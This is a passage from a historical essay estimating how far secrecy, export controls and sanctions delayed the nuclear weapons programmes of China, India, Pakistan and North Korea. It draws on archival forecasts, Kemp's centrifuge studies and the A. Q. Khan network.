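The Soviet forecast of June 1959, that China would need at least two years to obtain enriched uranium, is a better starting point for estimating the delay. If China had obtained the uranium in mid-1961 and then taken nine months to test, as it did in 1964, it would have tested in the spring of 1962, two and a half years before the actual test. That is probably near the upper limit of the delay, since the forecast gave two years as a minimum. But the Soviets were arguing that withholding the model would do no harm, which gave them a reason to overstate the wait for uranium.

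Leaks, late construction and the famine would have used up part of those two and a half years even if the specialists had stayed. A reasonable estimate is that their withdrawal delayed the bomb by one to two years, though the record also fits a delay of a few months or nearly three years.

Historians also disagree about how much the Soviet pullout delayed China. Pollack's *The course of Chinese nuclear development* (1988) describes it as sudden and disruptive, and Shen and Xia think it may have slowed China considerably. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* claims that it came too late to cause a serious delay, because China already had about 6,000 specialists trained with Soviet help. But hardly any of them had run a diffusion plant. The Soviet Union had refused to take Chinese apprentices at its own plants, and the laboratory that China built in Beijing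 as a substitute was much smaller than the Lanzhou plant.

The Soviet refusal to supply a bomb model probably caused little delay by itself. Chinese designers began serious work in 1960 and had a fairly systematic understanding of how an enriched-uranium implosion bomb would behave by the end of 1962, a year before the Lanzhou plant produced its first suitable uranium. The model would have mattered more if the plant had started on time, because the uranium might then have been ready before the design.

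Soviet help sped up China's program much more than its withdrawal slowed it. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. *China Builds the Bomb*, the 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, gives the Chinese more of the credit. According to the Publishers Weekly summary of the book, Soviet help was critical at first, but the Chinese did most of the work without it. Both accounts can be true, because a small share of the work can include the steps that are hardest to do alone. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports and disputes Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years. Those claims, which would put an unaided Chinese bomb in 1979 or later, are much harder to believe.

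### Why American analysts expected plutonium

According to the State Department's 1962 *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62, April 25*, China might test a plutonium device in early 1963, but a delay beyond 1963 was more likely, perhaps by several years. That December, the Air Force dissented from a similar draft and predicted a test in 1963 or 1964.

Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, shows that the analysts then became more confident that China's first bomb would use plutonium. Earlier nuclear powers had started with it, and in the spring of 1963 U-2 photographs seemed to confirm a suitable reactor at Baotou, in northern China. The analysts knew that China was building a diffusion plant at Lanzhou but thought it too small to supply a bomb. An apparent Soviet official, whose statement the CIA circulated that March, may also have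 misled them. According to Burr's summary, he said that Soviet help had not covered how to build such a plant.

In July 1963 the analysts forecast that China could test a plutonium device by early 1964. Their date was only months off, but largely by luck. According to the official Chinese account, the country's production reactor was still under construction and did not start until October 1966. After the test, Air Force data showed that the bomb had used uranium-235. State Department analysts still doubted that the Lanzhou plant had been running long enough to produce the uranium, but they could not find another source in China and could hardly imagine that the Soviet Union had supplied it.

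The analysts had tried to infer the whole programme from the sites they could see. They did better with the test site, which satellite photographs revealed in the summer of 1964. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test was coming.

### Missing knowledge or missing equipment?

China had some excellent scientists, but not many. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the main nuclear research institute, had trained in Paris under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie for over a decade and returned in 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. In January 1955, Premier Zhou Enlai said that the work needed at least 300 to 500 specialists and that China had too few. He ordered universities to release physicists from administrative jobs. Qian himself held administrative posts as secretary general of the Academy of Sciences and vice chairman of a youth federation.

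The leadership helped make up for this by giving the nuclear program priority. In 1956 the party assigned 2,462 new university graduates to atomic energy and ordered almost 7,000 officials and workers to transfer from other jobs. The nuclear ministry took over a site that another ministry had spent two years preparing for an aircraft factory. After the break, 237 factories gave preference to orders from Lanzhou. British ministers had been much less able to make other departments give way.

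This priority also protected the programme from the worst of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions. Lanzhou's employees received extra food and fuel, though some still thought of going home to farm. The government postponed building a nuclear submarine to concentrate on the bomb and missiles. The famine must have slowed the supporting industries as well, but nobody has separated that delay from the effects of the Soviet withdrawal.

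A Western trade embargo had made China dependent on a single supplier, the Soviet Union. Without the embargo, China might have bought some pumps, valves and instruments elsewhere after 1960. Other suppliers would have been less likely to sell it a diffusion plant.

A lack of equipment and tacit knowledge therefore slowed China more than secrecy about physics did. Its scientists learned to design a bomb and produce hexafluoride fairly quickly, but the Lanzhou plant took over three years to start even with most of its machines in place. The plutonium programme, which had received almost no equipment, took longer still. Zhang's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stocks* dates the first production of plutonium to 1966, and China finished its large reprocessing plant only in 1970. Chinese leaders had chosen to put plutonium second, so the comparison exaggerates the value of the Soviet machines.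 But they made that choice because the machines for enriching uranium were already there.

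## India: a bomb from civilian supplies, 1955–1998

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Its calendar lag was 28 years and 10 months. Secrecy explains very little of this lag, because foreign governments and companies had been willing since the mid-1950s to supply most of what India needed to make plutonium. India then held separated plutonium for years before a prime minister approved a test. After the test, India's main suppliers cut it off, so we can compare the programme before and after supply controls.

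### What India could buy

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, had trained at Cambridge. He knew John Cockcroft, who by then ran Harwell, and Wilfrid Lewis, who directed research at Chalk River in Canada. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022) describes how these connections helped him buy his first reactors. In late 1954 Britain provided drawings and enriched fuel for a small research reactor, Apsara, which Indian engineers had running by August 1956. In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt reactor as development aid. The United States provided the heavy water, so the reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada, India and the US. Its design went back to work that Halban and Kowarski, former colleagues of Joliot-Curie, had done in Montreal during the war.

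CIRUS started up in 1960 and gave India irradiated fuel containing plutonium. To extract the plutonium, India needed to know how to reprocess the fuel, which British and Soviet chemists had found difficult. In 1959 Bhabha bought the designs for a reprocessing plant from Vitro International, an American company. Vitro's parent company had worked on the newest plant at Hanford, which had opened three years earlier. The American law of 1954 had made such sales legal, and this one caused no controversy. The Geneva conference of 1955 had already made much of the science public, but engineering drawings contain many details that published papers don't.

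Indian engineers finished the plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in February 1964, about five years after India bought the designs, and began reprocessing irradiated fuel that May. Britain had also needed about five years, from the first research in Canada to the first irradiated fuel at Windscale, but it had to work out the process itself. India had far less industry than Britain, so the designs probably saved it several years. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, counts the plant among many foreign contributions that were essential to the programme.

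The suppliers relied mostly on promises. Canada limited CIRUS to peaceful purposes, but the agreement's safeguards were minimal, according to the National Security Archive. By mid-1964 India had replaced the Canadian fuel with its own, and Bhabha argued that the safeguards no longer covered the fuel. The reprocessing plant came with no conditions because Indians had built it.

American officials became more worried as China approached its first test. In September 1961 one proposed helping India test a device before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea. The Kennedy administration instead offered India two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. The reactors came with safeguards and needed enriched uranium, for which India would depend on the United States. France offered reactors without safeguards, but the United States offered a loan of about $72 million, and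 India signed the American contract in 1963. The loan thus secured inspection rights at Tarapur that the United States would not have gained by refusing to sell, but these rights did not extend to CIRUS or Trombay.

### Ten years from plutonium to a test

China tested its bomb in October 1964. Eight days later Bhabha said on Indian radio that a stockpile of 50 atomic bombs would cost about $21 million. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed a bomb on moral and economic grounds, but members of his party wanted one. In a parliamentary debate that November he defeated a motion to make nuclear weapons, but accepted that India should develop nuclear devices for peaceful purposes. The United States was then studying whether nuclear explosions could be used to dig harbours and mine ore, and India seems to have begun similar studies around then. The CIA saw the Indian studies as a compromise,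 since opponents of the bomb could say that policy had not changed and supporters could expect the technical work to continue.

Shastri and Bhabha died within two weeks of each other in January 1966, and the explosives project lost the prime minister who had allowed it and its sponsor. Indira Gandhi, who succeeded Shastri, was at first isolated in her own party. Vikram Sarabhai, who succeeded Bhabha, told American visitors that June that national policy was against nuclear weapons, but that India could not sign away its right to defend itself. George Perkovich's standard history, *India's Nuclear Bomb*, explains such hesitation as a contest between two pressures for a bomb and four against, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Weapons*. One of the four against was poverty, since a bomb competed with economic development.

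The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) quotes Perkovich's conjectural dates for the eventual decision: support in principle had solidified by late 1971, work on the vital components began in spring 1972, and Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. India had just fought a war with Pakistan in which the United States favoured Pakistan. Gandhi had also received intelligence in early 1972 that Pakistan was starting its own weapons programme.

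Foreign officials had been estimating for a decade how soon India could explode a device.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Council staff | June 1963 | 1967–68 |
| US policy planners | October 1963 | 1969–70, if India decided in 1964 |
| Canadian atomic energy officials | March 1972 | At most a year from a decision |
| James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian official | March 1972 | Three to four years of preparation |
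| US intelligence agencies | August 1972 | A few days to a year from a decision |

India tested ten years after it began reprocessing. If the forecasts of 1963 were about right, a firm decision in 1964 would have produced a test between 1967 and 1970, so political hesitation accounts for roughly four to seven of those ten years and technical work for the rest. Even after years of studies, the components took about two years from 1972, longer than most of the officials expected. Bhabha's claim that India could explode a device within 18 months of a decision was therefore probably too optimistic. He probably underestimated the cost too. In 1965 he told an American visitor that he could make and test a crude device for about $10 million, but Perkovich puts the probable cost at $220 million over the five years before the test, according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

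The threat of losing foreign supplies may have added to India's hesitation. The State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi that it would treat even a "peaceful" explosive made with plutonium from American-assisted reactors as a breach of the supply terms. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. In February 1972 American analysts listed the loss of foreign assistance among India's reasons not to test. If Indian leaders shared this concern, their dependence on imports delayed the bomb before any supplier had cut India off. But the warnings did not stop Gandhi from going ahead in 1972, and the American embassy believed that outside pressure would have no effect on Indian policy.

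On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) wrote in an embassy cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water for peaceful purposes. India said it had kept its promise, because the explosion was peaceful.

### What the cut-off did to India's reactors

Most governments reacted mildly at first. Canada suspended its help with a power reactor and a heavy-water plant, but in June 1974 foreign donors increased their aid to India, and the United States delivered fuel for Tarapur as usual. In August, Canada began quiet talks about resuming cooperation, but they failed, and it did not reopen nuclear trade with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to the test, then tightened the rules for other exporters.

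In 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made further nuclear exports depend on the buyer accepting safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur reactors. CAPS (2024), an Indian defence research centre, says the halt broke the supply contract. France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s, so the reactors did not have to close.

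India could mine the natural uranium that its other power reactors used, but those reactors also needed large amounts of heavy water. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) compares India's known supplies with its needs. India's main heavy-water plants could in theory produce more than 300 tonnes a year, but by 1984 design flaws and operating problems had kept them from ever producing more than 50. The Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan, which had started up in 1972 with 216 tonnes of heavy water, leaked about 100 tonnes between 1977 and 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to supply 456 tonnes between 1976 and 1985. This filled much of the gap Canada had left, but the Soviet heavy water came with safeguards.

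India wanted its new reactors to be free of inspection. On the day of the test, American analysts noted that India was already building two large reactors without safeguards, presumably the pair near Madras. These started up in 1983 and 1985, nine and eleven years after the test. Each needed about 250 tonnes of heavy water, and a new research reactor, Dhruva, needed another 78 in 1985. An article in Foreign Policy counted 293 tonnes of uninspected heavy water then in use in these reactors that India could not account for, and concluded that India had either diverted inspected water or secretly imported some, probably from China.

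The Risk Report's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* supports the second explanation. It cites shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables as evidence that a West German broker, Alfred Hempel, sent Chinese, Norwegian and Soviet heavy water to India in the 1980s. India denies secretly importing any. If the documents are genuine, they show that the controls created a real shortage and that one broker could relieve it. India would hardly have imported heavy water secretly if it could make enough itself.

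It is harder to estimate how much the controls delayed India's nuclear electricity. Tellis finds "much truth" in the claim that sanctions caused long delays and cost overruns, but he also blames high capital costs, land disputes, faults in Indian reactor designs and the habit of building reactors one or two at a time. In 1954 Bhabha promised 8,000 megawatts by 1980. India had only 7,425 in 2024, 16 years after a civil nuclear agreement with the United States reopened much of the trade. The controls therefore cannot be the main reason for the shortfall. The slow start of the Madras reactors is better evidence that the controls caused some delay, perhaps several years, but failures at India's own heavy-water plants also contributed.

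### From the device of 1974 to weapons

The controls seem to have delayed India's nuclear weapons much less than its nuclear power. A supplier could withhold future deliveries of heavy water, but CIRUS already had the 19 tonnes it needed, lost hardly any, and ran until 2010. India could also mine its own uranium and had built its own reprocessing plant. By 1986 it had enough plutonium for five to ten bombs, according to Foreign Policy, although it had promised its suppliers to use that plutonium only for peaceful purposes.

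India also had a way to deliver a bomb. A British government panel noted in 1966 that India's British-supplied Canberra bombers could reach Chinese cities if they refuelled in the air. India took longer to develop missiles. In the mid-1960s NASA refused to share its Scout rocket technology with India, but a French company licensed India to build a smaller research rocket.

For several years after its 1974 test, India did not try to turn the device into a weapon. In August 1974 American analysts wrongly thought it was likely to begin a secret programme to make a few bombs. The National Security Archive dates the basic decision to produce weapons to the 1980s. Wilson Center's *Newly Declassified Docs on India’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1973-1976* (2015) notes that it is still disputed how far the leaders of 1974 had an arsenal in mind. But the 24 years between the 1974 test and the weapon tests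 of May 1998 are clearly not a measure of how long India needed to develop a weapon.

India probably had bombs that aircraft could carry by the early 1990s, roughly a decade after it began to consider them seriously. A shortage of plutonium may have slowed this work, since the Trombay plant was shut for repairs and expansion for much of the 1970s. Without the controls, India might have repaired the plant sooner and started Dhruva earlier. This could have brought deliverable weapons forward by a year or two at most, and perhaps not at all, because a few bombs needed only the plutonium that CIRUS could supply. The controls had more effect on the size of the arsenal India could build.

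### Did denial make India self-sufficient?

Indian scientists often say that the restrictions forced them to learn to make everything themselves. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who later headed the atomic energy programme, made this case in a memoir reported in The Tribune's *1974 curbs pushed India to nuclear self-reliance*. Khandwe (2026) likewise describes the years after the test as a time of "indigenisation and standardisation". There is good evidence for this view. Since the Madras reactors, India has built its power reactors largely by itself, and its designs have grown from 220 to 700 megawatts each. It has also built centrifuge plants to enrich uranium, and eventually made enough heavy water to export it.

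But India had wanted self-sufficiency long before 1974. Bhabha had bought drawings where he could so that Indian engineers would learn by building, and Indian firms were already making much of the equipment for the Canadian reactors in Rajasthan. India would therefore probably have reached self-sufficiency without the cut-off, though perhaps in fewer fields. The cut-off made domestic production more urgent by removing the easier option of importing, but it also removed foreign help that would have sped that production up. India's heavy-water plants show both effects, since they performed badly for years before they succeeded.

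Chidambaram adds that the test may not have caused the restrictions, because India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have brought them anyway. The timing of the 1970s restrictions is evidence against this. India had made its refusal clear from 1968, but Canada kept helping with reactors until the explosion, and the United States was still delivering fuel a month after it. His argument fits the stricter supplier rule of 1992 better, since that rule applied whether or not a buyer had tested. Even then, exporters disagreed on how to apply it. According to *The Indian-Russian Light Water Reactor Deal*, the United States objected that Russia's sale of two large reactors to India broke the supplier guidelines, but Russia went ahead.

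The cut-off may even have increased the amount of plutonium India could use in weapons. Suppliers would sell heavy water only for reactors under inspection, and India could not use the plutonium from those reactors in weapons. But India could run uninspected reactors with its own or smuggled heavy water. Foreign Policy estimated in 1986 that three new uninspected reactors could make enough plutonium for 15 bombs a year, more than India had accumulated in the previous two decades. India had planned at least two of these reactors before the cut-off, so it did not get the idea from the controls. However, the controls left suppliers with little to offer in exchange for inspections.

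## Pakistan: copied centrifuge designs and export controls, 1972–1998

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons on 28 May 1998, seventeen days after India resumed testing. Its calendar lag behind the first US test was 52 years and 10 months, although it could probably have made a bomb by the mid-1980s. Its programme began in 1972, two years before the exporting states published their first trigger list, so it faced organised supply controls almost from the start. Pakistan got around them with gas centrifuges, which had made enrichment cheap enough for a poor country. Western governments had classified centrifuge research only after much of the basic knowledge had been published.

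### Why centrifuges changed enrichment

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. A machine's separation factor, one measure of how well it does this, is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the waste stream. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives typical values of 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge and at most 1.004 for a stage of gaseous diffusion. The gains multiply from one stage to the next, so even early centrifuges need only a few dozen stages to reach weapons grade, compared with thousands at China's Lanzhou diffusion plant.

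Centrifuge plants also need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion plants. Wood and colleagues put their consumption at about 160 watts per square metre of floor, roughly that of a restaurant, compared with 10,000 for diffusion. In 1960 engineers at Union Carbide, a contractor of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small centrifuge plant for weapons would need four megawatts, while a diffusion plant would need hundreds or thousands. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator.

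A plant of that size is easy to hide because it looks like any other industrial building, gives off little heat and leaks hardly any gas. American analysts had found Lanzhou from the air, but they could not expect to find a small centrifuge plant that way unless they already knew where to look.

### Published first, classified afterwards

According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), the United States led the world in centrifuge design until the Manhattan Project dropped the machine in 1944. The trial models kept breaking down. After the war, captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, including Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, solved the problem with a few changes that reduced friction and vibration. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports Kemp's finding that engineers had known nearly all of these techniques since about 1900. American engineers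 therefore lacked an idea, rather than better materials or tools.

Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington for a briefing in early 1957, and in 1958 recruited him to rebuild his centrifuge at the University of Virginia. Much of this work was unclassified. His progress reports included diagrams and photographs, and a final report followed in July 1960. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, has said that he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

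By then American officials had begun to worry, and they had already tried to keep centrifuges from Brazil. In 1954 the authorities in occupied West Germany refused to let a German firm sell Brazil three small centrifuges, but Brazil obtained them a few years later, after the occupation had ended. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge work. The four governments reached an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" in 1960–61 that covered new developments (Burr 2015).

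Few of those involved expected the secrecy to hold. British experts thought the open literature might already be enough to build an inefficient plant for bomb-grade uranium. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, told the Americans that secrecy came a "bit late". McCone thought the secret might be almost impossible to control but considered it "worth trying". Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, made the most hopeful argument. He pointed out that the Germans had published a great deal of theory but not their practical know-how.

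The negotiations also publicized the technology. Someone leaked them to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheap new route to the bomb.

Union Carbide's engineers estimated how much time secrecy might gain. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces their 1964 figures for a small secret plant that could produce enough uranium for a weapon.

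| Type of country | Examples given | Without knowledge of American work | With such knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry | Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited industry | Brazil, India, Israel | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry or technical skill | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

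These figures imply that secrecy delays an advanced country by three years and a middling one by two. It stops the weakest countries altogether, but a lack of advisers or equipment would also stop them, so we cannot tell from the table how much of that barrier is due to secrecy. The estimates were also unstable. Four years earlier, the same company had given 5, 6.5 and 8 years for the three groups. Its own team had found the work quite easy. According to the National Security Archive, no more than 15 people had made every component themselves and run a cascade, a set of linked centrifuges, in only 15 months.

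### Two routes to a Pakistani bomb

Koch's *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014) dates Pakistan's decision to pursue nuclear weapons to 1972. India had defeated Pakistan in December 1971, in the war in which East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Pakistan had run a reactor since 1965 but had very little industry to support a weapons programme. Its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, looked for money in Egypt, Libya and Saudi Arabia, and his planners worked on reprocessing and enrichment in parallel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

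Reprocessing at first looked like the easier option, because France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant. The United States pressed France to cancel, and France withdrew in 1978. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that such pressure may have turned Pakistan towards enrichment. In Koch's chronology, Pakistan did not produce plutonium for weapons until 1998, so the cancellation may have contributed to a long delay in producing it.

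Losing the French reprocessing plant probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb by two years at most. When a state pursues two routes to fissile material, blocking one delays its bomb only if that route would have been faster. India had needed about five years to turn purchased designs into a working reprocessing plant. At that pace, Pakistan's 1976 agreement with France would have produced a plant in about 1981, two years before Pakistan had highly enriched uranium. But the plant was to be under international inspection, and so was the Canadian-supplied power reactor whose spent fuel Pakistan could have reprocessed. Bhutto's successors would have had to break their agreements openly to get plutonium from the plant. If they had been unwilling to do that, losing it did not delay the bomb at all.

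Enrichment depended on A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a laboratory under contract to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had developed centrifuges jointly through Urenco since 1971, and Khan saw Dutch and German designs through this work. India's test of May 1974 prompted him to offer Pakistan his help. He copied blueprints and noted which European companies supplied the parts, then returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, about 15 years after the secrecy agreement of 1960.

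Pakistan could not build a working centrifuge from the blueprints alone. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that they were incomplete and partly inaccurate, and that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan copied it. The blueprints also did not explain why the designers had chosen one material over another or how precise each dimension had to be. Kistemaker was at least partly right that unpublished know-how would be hard to replace.

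### Buying what the lists left out

Khan could not make most of the components in Pakistan, so the programme bought them abroad. Pakistan sent purchasing agents to its embassies, and Khan used his European contacts. Within a few years they had collected enough equipment to begin a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

The trigger list covered complete centrifuges but few of the ordinary industrial products that a centrifuge plant also needs, so a European company could often sell these goods to Pakistan legally, even if it suspected what they were for. Supplier countries did not agree on common rules for dual-use goods until 1992, about nine years after Pakistan is thought to have produced its first highly enriched uranium. Governments sometimes tightened their own rules, but Pakistan could then try another country.

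### Eleven, fourteen or twenty-six years

The choice of end point changes the measured length of Pakistan's project more than that of any other country's project covered so far. Koch's chronology gives the following dates.

| Milestone | Year | Years from the 1972 decision |
|---|---|---|
| First enrichment, to a low level | 1978 | 6 |
| Highly enriched uranium, and a "cold" test | 1983 | 11 |
| Bombs that aircraft could deliver | 1986 | 14 |
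| Nuclear tests | 1998 | 26 |

A cold test sets off a bomb's explosives around a core that cannot produce a nuclear explosion, such as one of depleted uranium, so designers can check much of the weapon without revealing it to the world. Khan himself gave the 1983 date for highly enriched uranium to a Pakistani newspaper in the week of the 1998 tests. Koch writes that the date is widely accepted, though Khan liked to take credit and had a reason to date his success early.

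The 26 years from 1972 to 1998 are a poor measure of how difficult the project was, since Pakistan had deliverable bombs for twelve of them. It most likely built its first bomb between 1983 and 1986, so the project probably took 11 to 14 years, a little longer than China's and about twice as long as Britain's.

Chinese help makes the date less certain. Khan wrote, in accounts reported by the *Washington Post* in 2009, that China had given Pakistan a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs. China has not confirmed this. Khan was by then in dispute with his own government and wanted to show that he had not acted alone. The evidence is better for the design than for the uranium, because the drawings from Khan's network that Libya handed over when it gave up its weapons programme included Chinese text.

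If China did supply the uranium, Pakistan could have built a bomb before Kahuta had produced enough for one, and Western controls on centrifuge parts did not determine the date. The Chinese design may have mattered less, because Pakistani engineers had been working on the weapon since the 1970s and were ready for a cold test at about the time Kahuta began to produce suitable uranium. Western suppliers could not have prevented either transfer, since China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

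### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that supply controls can no longer stop a determined state. He writes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

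Jenkins, in a review of the article, reports that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", though the two counts may not cover the same group. Some teams were tiny. Australia's began with two people and had three to six researchers for its first three years. Participants in Brazil's early programme remember a staff of ten to twenty. Kemp finds that countries developing a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average.

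He concludes that the technological barrier of the 1950s disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what a centrifuge requires. Governments should therefore pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Most of the countries in his study, such as Italy and Sweden, learned to make centrifuges and never built a weapon.

That last fact also weakens the argument. A laboratory that has built one good centrifuge still has to make many more, connect them and keep them running for months before it has enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Hardly any of Kemp's countries tried to do this in secret and against the wishes of their suppliers. Pakistan is the only state whose first bomb used uranium from centrifuges, and its programme used stolen designs, foreign parts and possibly uranium from China. Iraq, whose programme director had Zippe's published report, made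 little progress until several German engineers agreed to help. Libya failed even after buying designs and components from Khan.

Kemp replies that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme. He may well be right, but he also accepts that technical barriers make such weaknesses worse, and many states that want a bomb have weak institutions. According to Jenkins, Kemp also thinks controls force a state to develop its own machines, spend time fixing faults and settle for poorer performance. So Kemp accepts that controls cause delay, and disagrees with their defenders mainly about how long it lasts and whether a policy should depend on it.

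### Whether the stolen designs helped

Montgomery argues that Khan's theft of centrifuge designs slowed Pakistan down, contrary to the usual account that it gave Pakistan the bomb. Pakistani engineers gave up their plans for a simpler centrifuge with a single short rotor and adopted Khan's more complicated design, which forced them to change all their plans for the enrichment plant. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani machine took six years to develop, three times the average for simpler, domestically designed centrifuges.

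The theft probably delayed Pakistan by less than the four years that a simple comparison gives. The two-year average comes largely from countries with better industry than Pakistan had, and simpler machines each do less work, so Pakistan would have needed more of them. The centrifuge design also accounts for only part of the time, since Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 but took another five years to reach weapons grade.

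According to the American forecast of 1964, a country like Pakistan would need about nine years to succeed if it had technical advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work. Pakistan had roughly equivalent help, and nine years passed between 1974, when Khan was copying the designs, and 1983. This single match could easily be luck, but it suggests that Pakistan was not unusually slow for a country in its position. According to the same forecast, such a country could not succeed alone, but by the 1970s a Pakistani engineer could buy better tools and read much more than one could in 1964.

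It is therefore unclear whether the stolen blueprints sped up Pakistan's program at all. Khan's knowledge of suppliers probably helped more, because Pakistan would have had to import parts for almost any centrifuge it chose.

### What the controls and sanctions delayed

Secrecy about centrifuge designs cannot have delayed Pakistan for long. Khan had the designs within about three years of the decision to build a bomb, when Pakistan was still hoping for a French reprocessing plant. A lack of tacit knowledge caused a longer delay, perhaps a year or two, because Pakistani engineers had to work out for themselves what the drawings left out.

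The effect of export controls is harder to estimate, because no published record shows what the engineers at Kahuta were waiting for at each stage. Kahuta took five years to go from first enrichment to weapons-grade uranium, so controls could have delayed that stage by no more than about five years, and any new plant would have needed some of that time anyway. If Kahuta needed about three years to start up, as Lanzhou had, missing parts, a troublesome design and other problems would account for the other two. It seems plausible that all supply controls together, including the loss of the French plant, caused a delay of one to three years.

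American sanctions probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb very little, because the United States lifted them when they mattered most. It cut off most aid in April 1979 over the enrichment plant, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, it wanted Pakistan's help in arming the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981, and aid resumed on a much larger scale. Aid stopped again only in October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush would not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. By then Pakistan had passed every milestone in Koch's chronology up to a deliverable bomb. The National Security Archive calls the American effort "half-hearted" for this reason.

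American pressure may have had more influence on what Pakistan did with its bombs. In 1989 its civilian and military leaders decided to slow the programme down. According to Koch, they did so mainly because they believed they already had enough to deter an attack, and they may also have wanted to reassure the United States. Pakistan then waited nine more years to test. Fear of further sanctions could explain part of that wait, but Pakistan had already lost its American aid in 1990 and still held back. After India tested in May 1998, Pakistan tested within three weeks despite strong American objections.

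### From buying to selling

The controls were too weak to stop Pakistan's purchases, but they unintentionally pushed it to buy through middlemen and under false descriptions. By the mid-1980s, Khan had dependable suppliers in several countries and began selling old centrifuges that Pakistan was replacing. Iran has told the IAEA that it received its first blueprints and components from a foreign source in 1987, and inspectors later identified the source as Khan's network. Iraq turned down a similar offer because it suspected a trap. Libya and North Korea both bought from Khan, although North Korea's first bomb used plutonium.

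Pakistan passed on what it had acquired, much as France had done with Israel. France had supplied a reactor and an underground reprocessing plant, while Khan could ship just drawings and crates of parts. The machines his customers received had the faults of the old design. His customers also bought the same recognisable components from the same suppliers, which helped American and British intelligence follow the trade. According to Montgomery, the two services had infiltrated the network so thoroughly by 2003 that they could track one shipment for Libya from the factory and have it intercepted at sea.

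## North Korea: from published designs to a tested bomb, 1965–2017

North Korea first tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The explosion was so weak that Hymans counts the test as a failure, and he dates the project from 1980 to the second test, in May 2009. By his count it took 29 years, longer than any other successful project. North Korea spent little of that time rediscovering secrets. Britain had described a similar type of reactor in print in 1956 to the one that made North Korea's plutonium, and the North Korean reactor stood idle for eight of the 29 years under an agreement with the United States.

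### A reactor from the open literature

The Soviet Union trained North Korean physicists and supplied a small research reactor, which started up in 1965 at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, writes that the reactor came under IAEA safeguards in 1978. By then, North Korean chemists had separated some plutonium, but far too little for a bomb. Hymans therefore seems wrong to list North Korea among the states that had no research reactor before they decided to seek a bomb.

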